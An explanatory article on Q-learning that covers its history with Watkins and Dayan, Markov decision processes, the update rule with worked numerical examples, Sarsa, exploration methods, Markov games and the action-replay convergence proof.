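# Q-learning and its place in the theory of multi-agent learning

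## What problem was Q-learning invented to solve?

Q-learning is a method of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The agent estimates how good each action is in each situation and corrects the estimate after every step, without needing a model of its surroundings. Chris Watkins presented the method in his 1989 doctoral thesis at Cambridge. In 1992 he and Peter Dayan proved that the estimates converge to the right values when one agent learns alone in a world whose rules stay fixed. Other researchers then applied the method to several agents in a shared world, where the 1992 proof no longer applies because each agent's surroundings include other learners.

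### Delayed rewards

In his lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning*, Watkins describes a flaw in an old account of animal learning, in which an animal tries each of two alternatives many times and comes to choose the better rewarded one more often. Suppose a rat has to run to a cup to get its reward. It has received nothing when it is half-way there, so why does it not learn that going half-way brings no reward, and stop setting out? The same puzzle arises wherever an unpleasant effort has to come before a good result.

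Watkins describes how he came to this problem in a short history of the field, also titled *Reinforcement Learning*. As a graduate student at Cambridge from 1982 to 1985, he tried and failed to formalise Jean Piaget's theories of how intelligence develops in children, then left for a job at the Philips research laboratories in Surrey. In 1987 Philips sent him to a machine learning workshop in Irvine, California. Bored during a talk, he asked the speaker whether he had done any work on animal learning. "Oh that's all been done", the speaker replied. Watkins realised that it had not, and that he had seen no machine learning research on the subject. In the coffee break Richard Sutton, who had liked the question, gave him some reprints.

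One of them was a 1983 paper by Andrew Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson about balancing a pole on a moving cart. Their system was never told which way to push. Its only training signal was a failure signal, which came when the pole fell past a critical angle or the cart hit the end of its track, perhaps long after the push that caused the failure. One part of the system chose the pushes, and the other, the "critic", learned to turn the rare failure signal into a moment-to-moment evaluation of how well the system was doing. Watkins read the paper over and over on the flight home. The algorithm worked, but he could not connect it to any theory he knew. He found the theory in the Philips company library, in Richard Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus's 1962 book *Applied Dynamic Programming*.

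### Markov decision processes

The book introduced Watkins to the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of one agent making decisions in a world that moves from state to state. In the version relevant here, there are finitely many states and actions. At each step the agent observes the current state s and chooses an action a. It then receives a reward r, a number whose average R(s, a) depends only on s and a, and the world moves to a next state s' with probability P(s' | s, a). The Markov property means that, given the current state and action, what happens next does not depend on the earlier history.

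A policy π is a rule giving the action, or the probabilities of the actions, in each state. It is stationary if it does not change over time. To compare policies we need a single number for a whole stream of rewards, and the usual choice is the discounted sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is below 1 the sum stays finite even when the process never ends, since rewards of at most r_max can add up to no more than r_max / (1 − γ). Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, give two equivalent readings of γ. It can be the weight the agent puts on a reward one step further off, or it can be the chance that the process survives each step, as when a robot's battery fails with probability 1 − γ.

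The value of a state under a policy, V^π(s), is the discounted sum the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π. The Q-value, Q^π(s, a), is what it can expect if it first takes action a, whether or not π would have chosen it, and follows π from then on. Write V* and Q* for these quantities under optimal play. They satisfy

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s' P(s' | s, a) max_a' Q*(s', a')

This is the Bellman optimality equation. The value of an action is its expected immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. Q* appears on both sides, but when γ is below 1, exactly one function satisfies the equation.

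The value of a state is the Q-value of its best action, V*(s) = max_a Q*(s, a). Q* is much more useful to a learner than V*, because an agent that knows Q* can just take the action with the largest Q-value, whereas an agent that knows only V* needs P to work out where each action is likely to lead. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, identified this as the reason Q-values are useful.

### Value iteration, and why an animal cannot run it

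If P and R are known, dynamic programming offers several ways to compute the optimal values. The simplest is value iteration. Start with a guess, say V(s) = 0 everywhere, and then sweep through all the states again and again, each time replacing

V(s) ← max_a [ R(s, a) + γ Σ_s' P(s' | s, a) V(s') ]

Each sweep shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ, so the guesses close in on V*.

An example from Albrecht and colleagues shows the procedure at work. A Mars rover must get back to its base. It can go straight down a steep slope, which gets it home half the time (reward +10) and destroys it half the time (−10). Or it can take a longer way past two sites, A and B. The leg to A succeeds with probability 0.9 and the leg from A to B with probability 0.8; each costs 1 if it succeeds, and if it fails the rover is stuck for good at a cost of 3. The last leg, from B to the base, always succeeds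 and pays 10. At either site the rover may also turn back, at a cost of 1. With γ = 0.95 the sweeps go like this:

| Sweep | Start | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 6.2 | 10 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 6.2 | 10 |

After one sweep, only Site B, next to the base, has a good value, and at Site A turning back still looks best. On the second sweep, B's value reaches A, whose value becomes 0.8 × (−1 + 0.95 × 10) + 0.2 × (−3) = 6.2. On the third, it reaches the start, where the long way is now worth 4.1 and the slope is worth 0. Further sweeps change nothing. Each sweep carries the final reward back one step, until it affects the first decision. The best route also depends on γ. With γ = 0.5, the long way is worth −0.03 and the rover should risk the slope.

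To fill in the second row, one has to know that the leg from A to B succeeds with probability 0.8 and update all the states at once, including states the rover has never visited. *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks* (Barto, Sutton and Watkins, 1989) points out that dynamic programming methods are not learning methods, because they rely on complete prior knowledge of the task. An agent inside the world occupies only one state at a time. When it tries an action, it sees one reward and one next state, but not the probabilities behind them.

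Researchers had already worked on methods that estimate P and R from experience and run value iteration on the estimates. Watkins and Dayan objected that treating the current model as if it were accurate "costs dearly in the early stages of learning", when the model is still poor. Watkins also had a biological reason for looking elsewhere. Behavioural ecologists were using dynamic programming to calculate what an animal ought to do, but in his thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989), he thought it implausible that animals do such calculations themselves. He remembers asking himself whether a small animal living in an MDP whose structure it does not know could learn an optimal policy, and how much it would have to remember.

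### Temporal differences and the thesis

He drew on temporal-difference learning, which Sutton had developed from the critic in the pole-balancing system. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, treated it as a general way of predicting how an incompletely known system will behave. Suppose an agent wants to estimate V^π(s) for the policy it is following. A temporal-difference learner updates its estimate after one step. It takes the reward r it has just received, adds γ times its current estimate for the next state s', and moves its estimate for s towards r + γV(s'). The agent could instead add up all the discounted rewards that follow and move its estimate towards the total, but in a process that never ends it would wait for ever.

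That target rests on another guess, which may be wrong, but it also contains one piece of real data, the reward r. Barto and colleagues cite a result from Watkins's thesis that such a target is on average better than the estimate it corrects. They also report Sutton's finding, which they call surprising, that the one-step target is often a better guide to the expected return than the return the agent actually receives.

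Halfway to the cup, the rat has had no reward yet, but it has reached the cup from that state before, so it can learn from the state's value in place of the missing reward. This method was in use before it had a name. Arthur Samuel used a version of it in his 1959 checkers program, and in 1977 Paul Werbos suggested combining such methods with dynamic programming.

Temporal-difference learning in this form evaluates a policy but does not improve it. In the pole-balancer, the separate part that chose the pushes handled improvement. Watkins saw that this two-part design belonged to a family of methods that carry out dynamic programming bit by bit, from experience. He worked through the family and arrived at one-step Q-learning, which he calls "the simplest method of all". It applies the temporal-difference idea directly to the Q-values of optimal play, so a single table both evaluates actions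 and guides the choice among them. Watkins answers his question about memory by noting that, apart from the table, the agent has to remember only the previous state and action, for one time step, yet it can learn a policy that works well over a far longer time.

Barto was on sabbatical at Watkins's old college in the spring of 1989. He read a draft, passed it to Sutton, and agreed to act as external examiner, and his coming return to the United States gave Watkins a deadline. Watkins submitted the thesis in May. In the abstract of *Learning from Delayed Rewards*, he says he proves that the method works, but on *PhD Thesis*, the web page where he keeps a scanned copy, he calls the proof only a sketch. Dayan, then a graduate student in Edinburgh, wrote to him that the sketch did not show that the method converges with probability 1, meaning that the estimates reach the right values on every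 run except for a set of runs with total probability zero. Their 1992 paper proved that it does. By then Watkins had left Philips and was working for hedge funds in London.

### More than one player

An MDP has one decision-maker. Game theory provides the tools for problems with several, and the simplest is the matrix game. Each player chooses one action without seeing the others' choices and gets a payoff that depends on all the choices, and then the game ends. The three examples below are standard, and Albrecht and colleagues use all of them. In the tables, the first number in each cell is the payoff to the player who picks the row, and the second is the payoff to the player who picks the column.

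In a zero-sum game the two players' payoffs cancel. Rock-paper-scissors is one. Paper beats rock, scissors beats paper and rock beats scissors. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1, and if both make the same choice they get nothing.

A player who always plays the same action in this game will lose to an opponent who notices. A mixed strategy avoids this by choosing actions at random with set probabilities. A player who picks each action with probability 1/3 gets 0 on average, whatever the other player does.

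When both players do this, their policies form a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of policies, one per player, where no player can gain by changing only their own. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game of this kind has at least one Nash equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. In rock-paper-scissors, this pair of policies is the only one.

In a team game all players share one reward:

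| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

The two players have identical interests, but they still have to coordinate their choices. The game has three equilibria, in which both play A, both play B, or each tosses a fair coin to choose. In the third, either action earns a player 5 on average, so neither has a reason to change, although both could be getting 10.

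A general-sum game puts no restriction on how the payoffs relate. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player cooperates or defects:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −5, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −5 | −3, −3 |

A player who defects gets 0 instead of −1 if the other cooperates, and −3 instead of −5 if the other defects. Defecting is better either way, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the one-shot game. Both players get −3, though they would each get −1 if both cooperated. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone because it only requires that no player can gain by changing its action alone.

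A Markov game, also called a stochastic game, puts such interactions into a world with states. Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in 1953, and *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Littman, 1994) brought it into machine learning. The game has a set of states and n players, each with its own set of actions. In state s, all the players act at once, choosing a₁, …, aₙ. Player i receives a reward with average R_i(s, a₁, …, aₙ), and the next state is s' with probability P(s' | s, a₁, …, aₙ). Each player tries to maximise its own discounted sum of rewards. Zero-sum, team and general-sum mean the same as before. Nash equilibrium does too, except that each player chooses a policy for the whole game instead of a single action.

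Both earlier models are special cases of the Markov game. A Markov game with one player is an MDP, and one with a single state is a matrix game that the same players repeat at every step.

Every MDP has a stationary, deterministic policy that is at least as good as any other policy from every state. In many Markov games, as Littman points out, no policy is best in this sense, because how well a policy does depends on the other players, and a player may have to randomise to avoid being second-guessed. Game theorists usually assume that the players know the payoffs and can work out how to play in advance. In multi-agent learning, the players are usually assumed to be in a situation closer to that of Watkins's animal. They know neither the transition probabilities nor the reward functions, often not even their own, and have to learn from experience.

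## How does the Q-learning update work?

The Bellman optimality equation contains averages that an agent cannot compute without P and R. Q-learning replaces them with the single reward r and next state s' that the agent observes after taking action a in state s. It then moves the old estimate of Q(s, a) part of the way towards the result.

### The rule

The agent keeps a table with one Q-value for each pair of state and action. After each step it changes the entry for the state it was in and the action it took:

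Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s', b) ]

The expression in square brackets is the target. It has the same form as in temporal-difference learning, except that the estimate for the next state is the largest entry for s', max_b Q(s', b). Watkins and Dayan describe this value as "the best the agent thinks it can do" from there. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the target gets relative to the old estimate. The update leaves all other entries unchanged.

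Many texts write the same rule as

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s', b) − Q(s, a) ]

The term in brackets is the temporal-difference error, which is the target minus the old estimate. If the step turned out better than estimated, the error is positive and the table entry rises.

The Mars rover's leg from Site A to Site B shows why α should be below 1 when outcomes are random. The true value of attempting the leg is 6.2. Suppose the table already has the right value, 10, for Site B. The target is then −1 + 0.95 × 10 = 8.5 when the leg succeeds and −3 when it fails. With α = 1, the entry would keep jumping between these two numbers, while with α = 0.1 it would fluctuate around 6.2. If the agent uses α = 1/n on its nth attempt, the entry is the average of all n targets and converges to 6.2.

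A constant α gives weight α to the latest target, α(1 − α) to the one before, α(1 − α)² to the one before that, and so on. The entry never fully converges, but the early targets, which the agent computed from an inaccurate table, soon have little effect on it.

The full loop is short:

```
set Q(s, a) to some starting value for every state s and action a
observe the current state s
repeat:
    choose an action a, using Q(s, ·) and an exploration rule
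    take a; observe the reward r and the next state s'
    if s' ends the task:  target ← r
    otherwise:            target ← r + γ max_b Q(s', b)
    Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α · target
    s ← s'   (or a new starting state, if the task has ended)
```

### A two-state example

An example world has two states, A and B. In A, the action "stay" gives a reward of 1 and keeps the agent in A, while "go" gives a reward of 0 and moves the agent to B. In B, "stay" gives a reward of 2 and keeps the agent in B, while "back" gives a reward of 0 and moves the agent to A. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

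The best plan is to get to B and stay. Staying in B forever has a value of 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 2 + … = 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20. The other optimal values are then 0.9 × 20 = 18 for "go" in A, 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2 for "stay" in A, and 0.9 × 18 = 16.2 for "back" in B. So "go" is the better action in A, although its immediate reward is lower.

The agent knows none of this. It starts in A with a table of zeros and α = 0.5, and plays stay, go, stay, stay, back, go:

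| Step | State and action | Reward | Next state | Target | New Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, stay | 1 | A | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | A, go | 0 | B | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0 |
| 3 | B, stay | 2 | B | 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 2 | 1 |
| 4 | B, stay | 2 | B | 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9 | 1.95 |
| 5 | B, back | 0 | A | 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.225 |
| 6 | A, go | 0 | B | 0 + 0.9 × 1.95 = 1.755 | 0.8775 |

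The agent learns nothing about the value of going to B from its first trip, in step 2, because its entries for B are still zero. In steps 3 and 4 it finds that B gives high rewards, and its entries for B increase. When it makes the trip again in step 6, the target uses the updated entries, and Q(A, go) rises to 0.8775, above Q(A, stay), which is still 0.5.

These numbers are far below the true values of 18 and 17.2, but they are in the right order, and so are the two entries for B. If the agent now acted greedily, always taking the action with the largest Q-value, it would play optimally.

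### Off-policy learning and Sarsa

In step 5 the agent left B, although staying was better. This mistake did not lower the estimated value of going to B, because the target for "go" in step 6 used 1.95, the value of staying in B, regardless of what the agent would do once it got there.

Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it can learn the value of one policy from data produced by another, because its update does not include the policy the agent is following. The reward and the next state depend on s and a, but not on why the agent chose a, and the max assumes greedy choices after that. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) describes the rule as comparing "hypothetical" actions in the next state.

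An agent can act at random and still learn the optimal values, provided that it keeps trying every action in every state. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey*, call Q-learning "exploration insensitive" for this reason. Watkins and Dayan point out that the steps do not have to be consecutive, so an agent could learn from records (s, a, r, s') in any order, including records of another agent's behaviour. All this relies on the Markov property. If a second learner's actions also affect r and s', records from different times may reflect different reward and transition probabilities.

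Rummery and Niranjan (1994) introduced an on-policy alternative, which learns the value of the policy that the agent is following. Its later name, Sarsa, lists what each update needs: state, action, reward, state, action. The rule is

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s', a') ]

where a' is the action the agent actually takes in s'. On the six steps above, Sarsa would give Q(B, stay) only 1.5 after step 4, because the agent's next action was "back", with an entry of zero. After step 6, Q(A, go) would be 0.675 if the agent went on to stay in B, and 0 if it went straight back.

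The two rules can also disagree in the long run. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin for every action in the two-state world, for ever. With a suitably shrinking learning rate, the tables approach these values:

| | Q-learning | Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 17.2 | 7.525 |
| A, go | 18 | 6.975 |
| B, stay | 20 | 8.975 |
| B, back | 16.2 | 6.525 |

From the same data, Q-learning gives "go" the higher value in A, while Sarsa gives "stay" the higher value. Both are correct, because they estimate values for different future behavior. Q-learning estimates them for an agent that will play well from now on, and for that agent the trip to B is worth making. Sarsa estimates them for an agent that will keep choosing actions by coin toss. That agent is likely to leave B again soon, so the trip is not worth giving up a reward of 1.

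The difference matters when exploring is dangerous. A standard test is a grid in which the shortest path to the goal runs along the edge of a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and falling off gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. If the agent takes a random action one time in ten, Q-learning learns the values of the path along the edge, which would be optimal if the agent took no random actions, and the agent keeps falling off. Sarsa learns a longer path away from the edge and collects more reward during training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that, in general, Sarsa with a fixed amount of random exploration converges to the values of the exploring policy and not to Q*.

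Singh and colleagues proved that Sarsa can still reach Q* if the agent tries every action infinitely often in every state it keeps visiting, but becomes greedy in the limit. One way to do this is to explore with probability c/n(s), where n(s) is the number of visits to state s and c is a constant between 0 and 1. If the agent never explores, a' is always the greedy action, so the Sarsa and Q-learning updates are identical.

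Expected Sarsa is a version between the two. It replaces Q(s', a') with the average Σ_b π(b | s') Q(s', b) over the next actions under a policy π. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that averaging can reduce the variance that comes from sampling one next action, and that the method can be on-policy or off-policy depending on the choice of π. If π is greedy, the average equals the largest Q-value in s', and the rule is the same as Q-learning.

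### Choosing actions

The update rule does not specify how the agent should act while it learns. Always acting greedily can fail even in the two-state world. Suppose the agent starts in A with a table of zeros and happens to try "stay" first. Q(A, stay) rises to 0.5 while Q(A, go) remains at zero, so the agent keeps staying. Q(A, stay) approaches 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, and the agent never finds out about B.

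It therefore has to explore, meaning that it sometimes takes actions that do not look best. The simplest method is epsilon-greedy exploration. With probability ε the agent picks one of its m actions uniformly at random, and otherwise it takes the greedy one. If there is a single best action, the probabilities are

π(a | s) = 1 − ε + ε/m for the action with the largest Q-value, and ε/m for each of the others.

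Boltzmann exploration makes the probabilities depend on the Q-values themselves:

π(a | s) = e^(Q(s, a)/T) / Σ_b e^(Q(s, b)/T)

The temperature T, a positive number, controls how much the differences matter. When T is very high, all actions are almost equally likely, and as T approaches zero, the agent becomes greedy.

After the six steps above, the entries for A are 0.5 and 0.8775. Epsilon-greedy exploration with ε = 0.1 would choose "go" 95% of the time. Boltzmann exploration would choose it 59% of the time at T = 1 and 98% of the time at T = 0.1. Epsilon-greedy exploration depends only on which action ranks first, so it chooses a slightly worse action as often as a disastrous one. Boltzmann exploration chooses the disastrous action less often than the slightly worse one, but a good temperature depends on the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect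 as dividing T by ten.

How much a Q-learning agent needs to explore depends on which values it has to learn accurately. If it only needs a good route from one state, much of its table can be wrong. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) tested Q-learning with several values of ε on a planning problem. Q-learning converged in none of the runs with ε at 0 or 0.25, in 76% of the runs at 0.75, and in all of them when every action was random (ε = 1). But it found the optimal value of the starting state about seven times faster with ε = 0 than with ε = 1.

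Nanda and Chen (2025), in *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies*, derived bounds for an agent that acts uniformly at random with probability ε and follows the Boltzmann rule otherwise. When ε and T are small, the agent rarely tries anything new, so their bound on the error in the Q-values shrinks slowly, but the agent's behaviour ends up close to optimal. When ε and T are large, the Q-values improve faster, but the agent keeps choosing poor actions even after its Q-values become accurate.

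### Watkins's gridworld

In his teaching, Watkins uses a 500-by-500 grid (250,000 states) to show how complicated the behaviour of this simple rule can be. The agent has to find a small target near a "puddle", a bar of cells where all rewards are negative. After reaching the target, it restarts from a random cell. It explores epsilon-greedily with ε = 0.1. In the puddle world on his lecture slides, *Reinforcement Learning*, the agent moves north, south, east or west. The reward is −0.001 for each step, −0.02 for each step in the puddle, and 1 for reaching the goal, and γ is 0.99.

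On those slides the agent starts with a table of zeros, and its first trial is "a slightly self-avoiding random walk". The step cost pushes the value of each action it tries just below zero, so untried actions look better. When the agent first reaches the goal, only the last step before the goal gains value. The step before that can gain value only when the agent next passes through the same cell, and earlier steps gain value in the same way, one at a time. In the two-state world this took one extra trip. In the large grid, value may have to spread back through hundreds of cells, and the slides follow the agent for five million trials.

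Watkins's history page, also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, has two pictures of a half-finished run on the 500 by 500 grid. One maps the learned values, which spread outwards from the target by what he calls "slow back-chaining". They spread unevenly, in fingers, because of the random exploration. The other shows how often the agent visited each cell, which reveals "path habits", inefficient routes that the agent uses over and over. In this run the starting Q-values were below the true ones, so the first route to acquire value looks better than its unexplored neighbours. The agent leaves that route only on its occasional random moves, so a lucky early find can shape its paths for a long time.

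An obvious remedy is to start with Q-values that are too high, so that every untried action looks attractive until the agent tries it and its value falls. Kaelbling and colleagues used this kind of optimism on a grid of 3,277 states, treating every unvisited state as a goal, and Q-learning converged after 531,000 steps. Watkins agrees that high starting values work well on a grid as small as his, but he calls the agent "pathologically exploratory" because in a larger world it would spend far too long checking everything.

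He concludes that reinforcement learning "only provides half an algorithm", and that the other half is controlling exploration. How an agent explores can greatly affect how long it takes to reach a goal. Kaelbling and colleagues describe an environment, devised by Steven Whitehead, in which an agent that explores at random needs on the order of 2ⁿ steps to first reach the goal, where n measures the size of the environment. An agent that assumes every untried action leads straight to the goal needs on the order of n² steps. For n = 20, that is about a million steps compared with 400.

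## Why does Q-learning converge when one agent learns alone?

A Q-learning agent corrects each guess in its table using a target that contains other guesses. All of them may be wrong at the start, so it is not obvious that the table will settle down, let alone on Q*. Watkins and Dayan proved that it does settle on Q* by turning the agent's history into a card game. Within two years, other researchers had found a different proof, which relies on the fact that applying the Bellman optimality equation to any two tables brings them closer together.

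### The theorem and its conditions

The theorem applies to an agent that learns a table of Q-values in a finite MDP with γ below 1. Write αᵢ(s, a) for the learning rate it uses the ith time it takes action a in state s. The theorem has three conditions:

- The rewards are bounded, so that no reward is ever larger in size than some fixed number r_max.
- Every learning rate is at least 0 and below 1.
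- For every pair (s, a), the learning rates satisfy Σᵢ αᵢ(s, a) = ∞ and Σᵢ αᵢ(s, a)² < ∞.

Then, with probability 1, every entry Q(s, a) converges to Q*(s, a).

Finitely many learning rates below 1 have a finite sum, so the infinite-sum condition requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. The greedy agent that never left state A in the two-state world breaks this condition, and its entry for "go" stays at zero forever. Watkins and Dayan admit that the condition may look strong, but they point out that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one. When outcomes are random, any finite number of trials can give a misleading estimate of an action's value.

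Learning rates of 1/(i + 1)^ν meet both conditions on the sums when 1/2 < ν ≤ 1.

If the learning rates shrink too fast, the agent never fully corrects its starting guess. Suppose an action always ends the task with a reward of 10, its entry starts at 0, and the learning rate for the i-th update is 1/(i + 1)², so the rates have a finite sum. The updates leave 3/4 of the error, then 8/9 of what remains, then 15/16, and so on. The product of these fractions approaches 1/2, so the entry approaches 5 instead of 10.

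If the learning rates do not shrink, their squares add up to infinity and the noise never averages out. Borkar and Meyn (2000), in *The O.D.E. Method for Convergence of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning*, work out a simple case in which a constant rate α leaves the estimate with a lasting variance of ασ²/(2 − α), where σ² is the variance of the targets. For the Mars rover's leg from Site A to Site B, the targets are 8.5 and −3 with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, so σ² is 21.16. With α = 0.1, the entry keeps varying around the true value of 6.2 with a standard deviation of about 1.06. With α = 0.01, the standard deviation falls to about 0.33, but the influence of the starting guess takes about ten times as long to fade.

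The bound on rewards rules out cases where Q-learning has no finite value to converge to. Suppose the final action of a task gives a reward of 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible reward adds 1 to the expected reward, so the expected reward is infinite and the average reward the agent has seen grows without limit.

Watkins and Dayan sketch an extension to γ = 1 for tasks that are certain to end whatever the agent does. If the agent has probability at least p of finishing within any u steps, its expected total reward is at most u · r_max / p, and this bound can replace the one that discounting provides.

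The table matters because it lets the agent correct one entry without changing the others. If the agent in the two-state world had to store a single number for "stay" in both states, it could not store both of the correct values, 17.2 and 20.

### The card game

Watkins and Dayan construct an artificial MDP from the agent's history and call it the action-replay process. They describe it as a game played with a deck of cards. Each card records one step of that history: the state s, the action a, the reward r, the next state s' and the learning rate α. The cards lie in order with the newest on top, and the bottom card holds all the starting Q-values.

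A player of this game is in some state s and chooses an action a. The rules are:

1. Throw away cards from the top until one shows the pair (s, a).
2. Toss a biased coin that lands heads with the probability α written on that card.
3. On heads, collect the reward r on the card, throw the card away, and move to the state s' written on it. Then choose a new action and carry on with the cards that are left.
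4. On tails, throw the card away and look for the next one that shows (s, a).
5. If only the bottom card is left, collect the starting value of (s, a) and stop.

The player discounts later rewards by γ, just as the agent does.

Suppose the agent starts with Q(s, a) = 0 and uses a learning rate of 1/2. It takes action a in state s twice, and the task ends both times, with a reward of 4 and then 8. The Q-learning update moves Q(s, a) from 0 to 2, and then to (2 + 8)/2 = 5.

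In the card game, the player finds the card with the 8 first and collects 8 with probability 1/2. The probability that the player passes this card and collects 4 from the next one is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The player reaches the bottom card and gets 0 with the remaining probability of 1/4. The expected payoff is 1/2 × 8 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/4 × 0 = 5, which equals the entry in the table.

A third card shows why the player has to throw cards away. Suppose that between those two attempts the agent took action b in another state, u, received no reward and moved to s. Let γ be 0.9 and a be the only action in s. At that moment Q(s, a) was 2, so the update set Q(u, b) to 1/2 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.9. The later reward of 8 raised Q(s, a) to 5 but did not change Q(u, b).

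A player who starts in u with the full deck throws away the card with the 8, because it does not show (u, b). The next card shows (u, b), and with probability 1/2 it takes the player to s. Only the card with the 4 and the bottom card are left, so s is worth 2, and the game is worth 1/2 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.9. The discarded cards record exactly the experience that the agent did not yet have when it made the update.

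Lemma A of the proof states that this always works. After n steps, Q(s, a) equals the value of choosing a in state s with a deck of n cards and playing as well as possible from then on. The proof is by induction on n. With no cards above the bottom one, the player gets the starting value, so the claim holds. Now add an nth card on top. If it does not show (s, a), the player throws it away, and the agent's update left Q(s, a) alone as well. If it does show (s, a), then with probability 1 − α the player continues as if the card were not there, which is worth the old Q(s, a). With probability α the player gets r and moves to s' with n − 1 cards, which is worth r + γ max_b Q(s', b). Together these come to

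(1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s', b) ]

which is the Q-learning update.

### From the cards to the real world

Lemma A holds for any learning rates and any history, so it cannot by itself show that the table converges to Q*. Lemma B completes the proof by showing, in four steps, that the card game is almost the same as the real MDP when the deck is tall enough.

The first is that only a limited number of actions matter. Rewards after the first k actions add at most γᵏ r_max / (1 − γ) to the value, and this bound goes to zero as k grows. In the two-state world, rewards after the first hundred actions add at most 0.0005.

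Next, a player who starts high enough in the deck is unlikely to fall far during those k actions. To fall past a stretch of the deck in one action, the player has to toss tails on every matching card in it. The probability of that is the product of (1 − α) over those cards, which is at most e^(−Σα). Because the learning rates have an infinite sum, a long enough stretch makes this probability as small as one likes. The same argument applies to each of the k actions.

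The third step is to show that the expected rewards and transition probabilities in the game approach those of the real world. The expected reward for choosing a in state s is a running average of the real rewards, because each new card for that pair moves it a fraction α of the way towards the reward on the card. It converges to R(s, a) with probability 1, by a standard theorem, if the learning rates meet both conditions on the sums. The same reasoning applies to the probability of moving to each next state. With learning rates of 1/i, for example, all the cards for a pair are equally likely to be replayed, so the transition probabilities in the game are the frequencies the agent has observed. This step requires all the cards for a pair to come from the same R and P, which may not be true if other agents are learning too.

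Finally, small errors in the expected rewards and transition probabilities cause only small errors in value. If the expected rewards are off by at most η and the probabilities by at most η / r_max, then the value of k actions is off by at most η k(k + 1)/2.

To finish the proof, Watkins and Dayan pick any error ε. They choose k so large that ignoring rewards after k steps adds an error of at most ε/6 in the game and ε/6 in the real world. They then find a level of the deck above which the odds are accurate enough to add at most ε/3, and start the player so high that the risk of falling below that level adds at most ε/3. The total error is at most ε for any sequence of actions, including the best ones. So from some step on, every Q-value is within ε of Q*, however small ε is.

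The deck also connects Q-learning to methods that first estimate P and R and then plan. Watkins and Dayan observe that an agent with a good memory could put used cards back into the deck and learn from them again. If it did this forever, it would arrive at the optimal values for the P and R estimated from its records, which are the values a planner would compute.

Regehr and Ayoub (2021), in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*, rewrote the argument for students so that it needs only one outside result, the theorem about running averages. They keep the card game but replace the comparison over k actions with an inequality. In this inequality, the largest error in the table is at most γ times the largest error since some earlier time, plus terms that go to zero. Applying it repeatedly shows that the error goes to zero. The other proof is also based on the factor γ.

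### Why the Bellman equation pulls tables together

Write HQ for the table we get by putting a table Q into the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation:

(HQ)(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s' P(s' | s, a) max_b Q(s', b)

Q* is the table that H leaves unchanged. Let ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖ be the largest difference between matching entries of two tables. Then for every s and a,

|(HQ₁)(s, a) − (HQ₂)(s, a)| ≤ γ Σ_s' P(s' | s, a) |max_b Q₁(s', b) − max_b Q₂(s', b)|
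≤ γ Σ_s' P(s' | s, a) max_b |Q₁(s', b) − Q₂(s', b)| ≤ γ ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖

The rewards cancel in the first line. The second line holds because if no entry changes by more than some amount, the maximum cannot change by more than that amount. Some other ways of valuing the next state also have this property, including one for zero-sum games.

So H is a contraction, a mapping that brings any two inputs closer together by at least a fixed factor, here γ. H therefore has exactly one fixed point, and applying H repeatedly converges to it from any starting table. In the two-state world, a table of zeros has a largest error of 20. One application of H reduces this error to 18, and a second reduces it to 16.2.

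A Q-learning agent cannot apply H to the whole table at once, so a convergence proof must account for both noisy samples and uneven updates.

### Noise and uneven updates

Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, point out a mathematical advantage of Q-values here. In value iteration for V, the max is outside the average over next states, so the agent would need to know the average for each action before it could pick the largest. In HQ the max is inside the average. The agent can therefore take the max for the one next state it observes, and its target r + γ max_b Q(s', b) is correct on average. This means the Q-learning update has the form

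Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ (HQ)(s, a) − Q(s, a) + w ]

where w is random noise with mean zero, whatever happened before.

Updates like this belong to stochastic approximation, a theory that Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro began in 1951. They wanted to find where a function equals zero when they could only measure it with noise. The two conditions on the sums of learning rates come from this theory, and researchers often call them the Robbins-Monro conditions.

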